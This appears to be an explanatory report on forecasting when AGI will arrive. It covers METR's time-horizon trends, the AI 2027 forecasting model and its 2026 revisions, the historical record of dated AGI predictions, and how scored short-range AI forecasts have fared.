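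| Doubling time | At 50% success | At 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | November 2027 | September 2028 |
| 4 months | July 2028 | September 2029 |
| 196 days | January 2030 | November 2031 |

The doubling time affects the forecast dates more than the uncertain starting point does. Replacing the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 with either end of its interval moves the middle date in the 50% column by less than ten months, while the dates in the first and last rows of that column are more than two years apart.

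The 80% column assumes that both horizons double at the same rate. METR finds that their trends have been very similar, but the 50% horizon has recently grown faster. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it became 2.4 times as long, while the 80% horizon grew only from 49 to 70 minutes. Contributors to the forum discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* had noticed the same pattern in earlier models, and one suspected that training on automatically checked problems had weakened the link between a task's length and its difficulty for AI. The intervals are too wide to be sure that the gap is real, but if it is, the dates in the 80% column are too early.

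The formula gives no reason to equate a work-year with AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest a nearer threshold, with governments reconsidering any plan that assumes AGI is far off once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. On the three trends, AI reaches 50% success on a two-week (80-hour) project in October 2026, January 2027 and July 2027, respectively. These dates are close enough together to be useful for planning because 80 hours is less than three doublings from 12 hours, but the dates diverge more as the target gets further away.

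### Why a long task is not a job

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate jobs. First, the people it times are new to each task, so an employee who knows the project could do eight hours of METR's work in less than a day. Second, most of the tasks involve software, and METR expects horizons to differ enormously between fields. Third, its tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

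Reliability is a further problem. If a project has ten stages and a system succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it completes all ten without an error only 11% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they often notice and correct them, so the ability to recover may matter as much as the success rate. METR does require each of its long tasks to be a single connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task.

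OpenAI's own results suggest how large the difference might be. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice and that the gap is widening.

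Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below METR's 12 hours for a model released in February, which supports Naam's claim about the level. The increase implies a doubling every five months, slower than METR's recent trend but faster than its long-run one. At that rate, the horizon on real research tasks would reach a work-year in late 2030. This date is rough because each curve rests on only two points and OpenAI's estimates of human time may not match METR's. Still, the calculation shows that a poor result on real work can postpone the forecast by a couple of years without ruling out rapid progress.

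### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within about a year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began.

Unlike METR's straight line, the group's forecasting model includes a feedback loop. It tracks "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. As effective compute rises, AI does more of a developer's coding and gets better at choosing experiments, a skill the group calls "research taste". Algorithms then improve faster, which makes effective compute rise faster. Each author supplies a range of values for every uncertain quantity, and the model simulates many futures to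 produce a spread of dates.

The first major milestone is the automated coder, an AI system that an AI developer would keep over its human programmers if forced to choose. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which meets a similar test for research staff. "Top-expert-dominating AI", the forecast's definition of AGI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

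To date the automated coder, they originally decided what time horizon it would need and extended METR's trend until it got there. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the way they extended it. In many of their simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take only another 36, however many there are:

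4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at twelve hours or twelve seconds. titotal objected that this shape largely fixed the answer in advance and had little support in past data. METR's own comparison supports the second point, because a steady exponential fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

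In his reply, Lifland accepted some of the errors titotal had found but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that could do everything people can do could complete tasks of any length, so at some point its horizon must grow faster than any steady exponential. This is a good argument that the trend will bend upward eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend has started, or that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 2%. Lifland's own median for a slightly harder coding milestone was 2030 when the model gave December 2028, and he later thought 2030 looked more accurate.

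By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had acknowledged two "huge weaknesses" in the method: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about how sharply the trend should accelerate.

### From time horizons to coding speed

The authors now give most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's programmers. In a simplified version of the model, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

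5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. But the present uplift is disputed. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study of programmers found 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible value, would delay the date to spring 2030. The forecast therefore varies by two and a half years depending on the estimate of how much AI helps programmers today.

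The group also uses a third method, which extrapolates revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for an automated coder. He chose the inputs to all three himself, which makes the agreement less impressive. The group admits that it may have favoured values that confirmed its views, though it tried to choose them without looking at the results first.

Its earlier revisions show how much the dates depend on personal judgement. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons, including new METR data and shorter doubling times (4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to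 one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

### The November 2026 revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave the superhuman researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. In April he had not expected the automated coder, an easier milestone, until mid-2028.

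The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold, which would put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had earlier found progress running behind the scenario.

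Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The update kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and their median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. This is reasonable if the model is sound and something it considered unlikely has happened. But such a large surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case there is no particular reason to trust the few matching futures about what comes next. A search for faults in the model reached no firm conclusions. Simpler extrapolations in the same update mostly gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

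Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

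The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, but its authors want the whole industry to pause, or at least slow substantially, because they don't think companies are on course to make AGI safe. They also expect that China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the finished model, so a company that hurried to build AGI first might not keep its lead. An advocate of racing could still cite the forecast as the best evidence that AGI is near.

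## The record of dated predictions of AGI

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the latest in a series that began in 1950. The oldest predicted dates passed long ago, so sceptics can reply to anyone who says AGI is near that, before most of today's experts were born, experts were already promising it within twenty years. The strength of this reply depends on what the early forecasters said and on what a list of missed dates can prove.

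### From Turing to *Life* magazine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the test that now bears his name. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage from a person after five minutes of questioning. He was right about the hardware, since 10⁹ bits is 125 megabytes and a good home computer had that much memory by 2000, but the program took another quarter of a century. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, interrogators who chatted for five minutes took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. But Turing hadn't predicted when AGI would arrive, and passing for a person in a five-minute conversation is much easier than doing a person's job.

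Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, came closer to a forecast of AGI when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the sentence to 1965, when Simon republished it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who read many of the early forecasts in context for Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in face-to-face services, work on rough ground and some kinds of problem solving. But a worker can be worse than a machine at everything and still have a comparative advantage wherever the machine's lead is smallest. Simon was separating what machines could do from what it would pay to use them for, and his forecast of what they could do was wrong.

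I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, kept changing his predicted dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, for about 1994, give or take ten years. His expected wait had grown from 20 years in 1959 to 24 in 1970, though the predicted events weren't identical.

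The boldest prediction of the period was attributed to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, but he may never have made it. In a *Life* magazine article about a Stanford robot, Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Other researchers supposedly thought 15 years more realistic. Minsky vehemently denied the quotation, wrote a long rebuttal and still called it "made up" in a 1997 book. Darrach was careless. Muehlhauser points out that he misspelt the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could travel about the Moon for months when it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

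Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981. In 1967, Minsky had written that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". So although he denied making the three-to-eight-year forecast, he had still been far too optimistic.

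Famous quotations are also a poor guide to what the whole field believed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected AI at the adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. The most common answer therefore put human-level AI after 2022, which could still turn out to be right.

### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had gathered from the literature. Only 95 gave a date for AI with abilities comparable to a human's. The others included scenarios, plans and claims that AI was impossible.

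Forecasters expressed their dates in many ways, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, which he called its median date. If a forecaster had given a 50% chance of AI by some year, he used that year. For a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2045" would become 2032. For a group of experts, he took the middle answer. When a forecaster had dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged, because the collection had about as many predictions of one as of the other. Some phrases required judgement, such as "within thirty years", which could mean a deadline 30 years away or a range whose midpoint is 15 years away.

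The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly, because research on expertise finds that people judge best when they repeat a task and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts when AGI will arrive may never learn whether the prediction was right.

Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular beliefs about such predictions. One, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala rejected the law because only 12 (22%) of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

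The other belief is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, close enough to make the predictor's work seem important but too far off to embarrass anyone during their current career. Here they found some support:

| Group, as the paper labelled it | Predictions | 16 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 (39%) |
| Both | 95 | 34 (36%) |

Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence. Nearly two-thirds of the predictions lay outside the range, so "always" is a large exaggeration. They gave more weight to the similarity between the two groups, which suggested that knowing about AI made no difference to how people predicted it. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, so they inferred that newer predictions might well share the same flaws.

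### The missing experts

The comparison of experts with non-experts classified forecasters incorrectly. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert, only one marking predictions that rested on "expert authority", one of eight labels for how the forecaster had reached a date. That label applied to 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and at least three others appeared in both groups.

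In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) attributed the error to a misunderstanding between the two authors about what the data meant, and pointed out that Grace could find it only because they had published the data. By then, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had repeated the result. The research institute MIRI added a warning to its copy of the original paper in October 2017.

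The correction doesn't affect the paper's test of the Maes-Garreau law, or its findings that forecasters disagree widely and that 36% of all predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. But the paper is not proof that experts predict AI no differently from anyone else.

Armstrong's replacement figures, which Grace published, suggest that researchers working specifically on AGI predict differently from other groups. Of their predictions, 54% were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. Armstrong described the data as "incredibly sparse".

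### Sorting the predictors again

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a more thorough clean-up. The group removed duplicates, survey results recorded as one person's view, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI. It also added some missing predictions and ended up with 65.

AI Impacts recorded up to two years for each statement, whereas Armstrong recorded a single median date. The first was the latest year in which the speaker seemed to think AI less likely than not, and the second was the earliest year in which they seemed to think it more likely than not. A statement such as "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first. The medians were 2033 and 2037, a little later than the 2030 from Armstrong's method. These dates still depend on what people chose to talk about, since someone who says that AI will obviously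 exist by 3000 may expect it much sooner.

Among predictions made since 2000, the median year by which AI was judged more likely than not was 2033 for 13 AGI researchers, 2051 for 16 other AI researchers, 2030 for six futurists and 2101 for six others. These samples are small, but the 18-year gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is consistent with surveys in which people at AGI conferences also gave earlier dates. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* attributes such gaps at least partly to optimists choosing to work on AGI, though AGI researchers might also give earlier dates because they know more about the subject.

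Public statements are also biased toward early dates. People are more likely to announce a surprising belief than an ordinary one, as AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains, and a forecast of AGI in five years makes a better headline than one of AGI in sixty. Surveys, which also reach people whose views are unsurprising, gave dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. The collection isn't very diverse either. Muehlhauser estimates that about 70% of such predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

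AI Impacts also asked whether the expected wait for AI had changed over time. All six predictions made before 1980 had waits shorter than the whole collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time, or (½)⁶, so the early forecasters were probably unusually optimistic. But predictions made before and after 2000 had very similar waits.

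Predictions that keep putting AGI the same number of years away look suspicious, because a forecaster who has learnt something in twenty years should usually give a different answer. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* treats this pattern as some evidence against accuracy but not as proof. Some reasonable forecasts do stay the same as time passes. For example, if a radioactive atom hasn't decayed after a year, the expected wait is still as long as it was at the start.

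### Why every checked prediction has failed

Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, 100 people predicted when AGI would arrive, half of them saying in 20 years and half in 50. By December 2026, 150 of these 400 predictions have proved wrong, and the dates of the other 250 have not yet come. Every prediction that can be checked has therefore failed, but this will be true until AGI arrives, however good the forecasters are. If AGI arrives in 2030, the 50 people who said "50 years" in 1980 and the 50 who said "20 years" in 2010 will have been exactly right.

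Until AGI is built, a prediction can be proven wrong only once its date has passed, so predictions of 2200, or of never, are still safe. A list of failed predictions therefore contains only ones that were too early, even if just as many others are too late, and it can't show that the remaining dates are wrong.

The same problem undermines Armstrong and Sotala's inference from the 15 failed predictions. AI Impacts points out that failures come disproportionately from short forecasts made long ago. In the example above, every failed forecast was for 20 years, although only half of all forecasters gave that figure. If the failures still resemble the whole collection, later forecasters must have predicted fewer long waits than earlier ones, so the similarity is not evidence that the two generations think alike. Directly comparing predictions from before and after 2000 gives better evidence that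 they do.

Missed dates still count for something. They show that Simon was overconfident, and 70 years of work without AGI suggest that it is hard to build. A rule from the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts a number on this. For someone who starts with no idea of the yearly chance, and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the chance of success in the next m years after n years of failure is:

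m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Counting from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, n is 70. The chance of AGI in the next ten years is then 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. This is a starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI. It leaves out budgets, benchmarks and what current systems can do, any of which could justify a very different figure.

### Scores that depend on the definition

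The argument above assumes that AGI hasn't arrived, but Chen and colleagues claimed in February 2026 that it has. If they are right, the typical forecaster in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, where the median date was 2030, was a few years too cautious. Simon and Good would still be wrong, as would everyone who said 2100. The claim wouldn't change how any prediction is judged under the HLMI definition from the AI Impacts surveys.

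It is fairest to judge each prediction by its author's own definition of AGI, though many authors didn't give one. AI Impacts notes that "predict" is also ambiguous, since one person names the year when AI becomes more likely than not and another the year when it is almost certain.

The dates below come from what the ten people said or wrote at the time. Kurzweil's is in a passage that Armstrong and Sotala quote. Legg gave his in answer to Kruel's questionnaire. Musk gave his first date to the *New York Times* and the other two on Twitter, now X. Altman gave his to *Bloomberg Businessweek* and Hassabis to reporters in London. Amodei's is from *Machines of Loving Grace*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made his prediction in an open letter offering Musk a $100,000 bet, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave his for Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence*. In *AI timeline prediction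 data*, Armstrong admits that his collection includes a date he no longer believes. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem in logic that no machine could equal a human mind.

| Person | Stated | Prediction | What counts | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | By 2012, repeatedly | By 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test | Open; met on a lenient version |
| Legg | 2011 | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 | Roughly human-level machine intelligence | Open |
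| Musk | 2020 | In less than five years | AI "vastly smarter than humans" | Date passed; not met |
| Musk | 2022 | Surprised if not by 2029 | AGI, undefined | Open |
| Musk | 2024 | Probably in 2025 | AI smarter than any single human | Date passed; not met on any broad test |
| Amodei | 2024 | As early as 2026, perhaps much later | "Powerful AI", beyond Nobel winners in most fields | Not publicly met; a later arrival wouldn't refute it |
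| Altman | January 2025 | Probably by January 2029 | AI does what very skilled people do in important jobs | Open |
| Hassabis | March 2025 | In five to ten years | A system with the full range of human capabilities | Open |
| Marcus | 2022 | Not by the end of 2029 | AI passes at least three of five set tests | Open |
| Brooks | 2018 | 50% by 2200 | AGI | Open |
| Armstrong | 2007 | 2207 | Human-level AI | Withdrawn by 2012 |
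| Lucas | 1961 | Never | A machine equal to a human mind | No date to miss |

Kurzweil and Legg are the clearest exceptions to the rule that AGI is always twenty years away. Neither has been proved right, but they have not kept pushing their dates back. Kurzweil has predicted 2029 since the late 1990s, when it was about thirty years away, and it is now three years away. Legg was still giving 2028 an even chance in 2023.

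Kurzweil may already be right if a five-minute Turing test counts, since Jones and Bergen's result satisfies one. But in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a much stricter version, with interviews lasting hours. Marcus offered Musk a bet on five tests that are stricter in a different way. They include explaining a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk never accepted. The terms of Marcus's bet are more precise than any the company heads have offered, though an AI could pass three of the tests without being able to cook.

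A person's record can also look better or worse depending on which remarks you count. In 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, within two or three years, a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. That prediction has held up fairly well, but neither its success nor Musk's two missed dates show whether Amodei's much more demanding "powerful AI" is near.

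FutureSearch, which charts the AGI dates of well-known forecasters, found that most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, though it concedes that its shared definition of AGI is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* judges that the heads of AI companies have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. It guesses that AGI will come later than they expect, but perhaps by only a few years. Using their track record this way is reasonable, but that record comes from nearer-term questions, and predicting when AGI will arrive is much harder.

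Credentials are no substitute for a record of dated predictions. Armstrong and colleagues compared the scientists who planned the Dartmouth workshop with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher outside the field who attacked its early optimism. They write that the scientists should have been more reliable by all reasonable measures, yet Dreyfus turned out to be right. That doesn't necessarily mean today's sceptics are right too, because Dreyfus was criticising programs built from hand-written rules, while modern language models learn from data.

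## The record of short-range forecasts

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035, but many shorter-range forecasts can already be checked, such as predictions of what a model would score on an exam by a certain date. In the best of these exercises, people gave probabilities on questions that someone else had chosen. These exercises are a fairer test of forecasting than famous quotations, which are often remembered because they were wrong.

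### Exam scores and an olympiad

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The two that mattered most were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the predictions for 30 June 2022 with the best results by that date:

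| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had thought the first two results very unlikely. When they started, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and they expected it to pass 50% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they were so optimistic.

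The Hypermind forecasters had some excuses, since Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed and Hypermind's software limited how uncertain a forecast could be. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, who faced no such limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

A year later, some forecasters had corrected their tendency to underestimate benchmark scores. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of Steinhardt's own registered forecast, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again much too low on MMLU.

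The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI results that followed:

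| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024. Superforecasters expected $4.50 a kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

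### Milestones in the researcher surveys

AI researchers have made similar mistakes, in both directions. Respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2026, but in March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade in the American history exam that able high-school students take for college credit. Respondents also expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's contest, in which the best student had scored 90. The model used far more computation than it normally would and was not sitting a live exam, but the forecast was still about 25 years too late.

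The same researchers were too optimistic about laundry. They expected a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical shop employee by about 2022, but none did. Their forecast of driverless trucks in 2027 could still turn out to be right.

The latest miss may be the most striking. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) counts this as a forecast beaten by decades, but notes that formally checking the result could take several years. Even if the proof fails, he argues, AI has since solved many other open problems.

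Some enthusiasts were also wrong about this milestone. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this prediction as false. If the September proof holds, his forecast was too early by less than a year, and the median researcher's forecast was 28 years too late.

### Forecasts for 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, tested people who already expected rapid progress. It had 421 respondents, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results for the end of 2025:

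| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
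| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These respondents forecast benchmark scores well, helped in part by OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model while the survey was open, which alone raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Their largest error was underestimating revenue. The starting figure was out of date, but even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many respondents had based their forecasts on two- or threefold growth.

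### The panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was more cautious. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

A reader pointed out that this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks was measured on only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, so luck could explain some of the jump, but probably not most of it, since Todd gives a score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems.

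In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, 18 minutes short of the experts' median forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

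The experts' longer forecast looks worse. The Institute reports that they gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Reaching eight hours from 3.1 takes about 1.4 doublings. That would happen by late October 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, or by early 2027 at METR's much slower long-run rate. Progress would have to slow sharply for it to take until 2030, and the experts' record gives little reason to trust their caution.

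Forecasting well one year didn't guarantee doing so the next. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, but her January 2026 forecast of the time horizon soon looked much too low. She had also forecast that January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and she later decided that this forecast had failed too. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she explains that when she checked, the case was "more ambiguous" than she had assumed.

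### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* forecast much faster progress than any panel did. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its authors, judged that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025, so a year's progress roughly matched what the scenario expected in eight months. They later put the figure at "more like 75%", using data up to July 2026.

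The figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. One of the slowest results was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario's forecast was that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

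Progress on coding time horizons was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecast's model, but only 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error. A critic could reasonably judge the forecast by the graph, since that is what readers saw.

AI also sped up research less than *AI 2027* had predicted. One of the graders said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that most of this low score came from a revised estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start. By November 2026 the group thought that AI research had overtaken the scenario, based on METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI 2027* was therefore judged too fast and then too slow within a year, partly because nobody measures research speed well.

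### Cars, radiologists, agents and code

The best-known errors in the other direction concern jobs. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors, "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road." Tesla didn't carry paying passengers in robotaxis until June 2025, when it started in Austin with a handful of cars and an employee in each. The technology did exist by Musk's deadline. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and by spring 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Musk was wrong about his own company and about how fast a service can spread from one city to others.

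Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have passed, and hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

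Hinton was partly right about software's ability to read images. In a large Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, radiologists who used AI had 44% fewer scans to read and found at least as many cancers. But radiologists also decide which scans to order, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors. A hospital that had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would now be short of staff.

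Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the year might see "the first AI agents 'join the workforce' and materially change the output of companies". Few companies could have pointed to such a change by December. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that the new reasoning models improved at mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, but these gains didn't carry over to tasks such as booking a flight or organising an event.

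Altman had only said "may", and his forecast was close to right for programmers. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. *AI 2027* described 2025 more accurately than Altman did, because it predicted that personal assistants would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programming.

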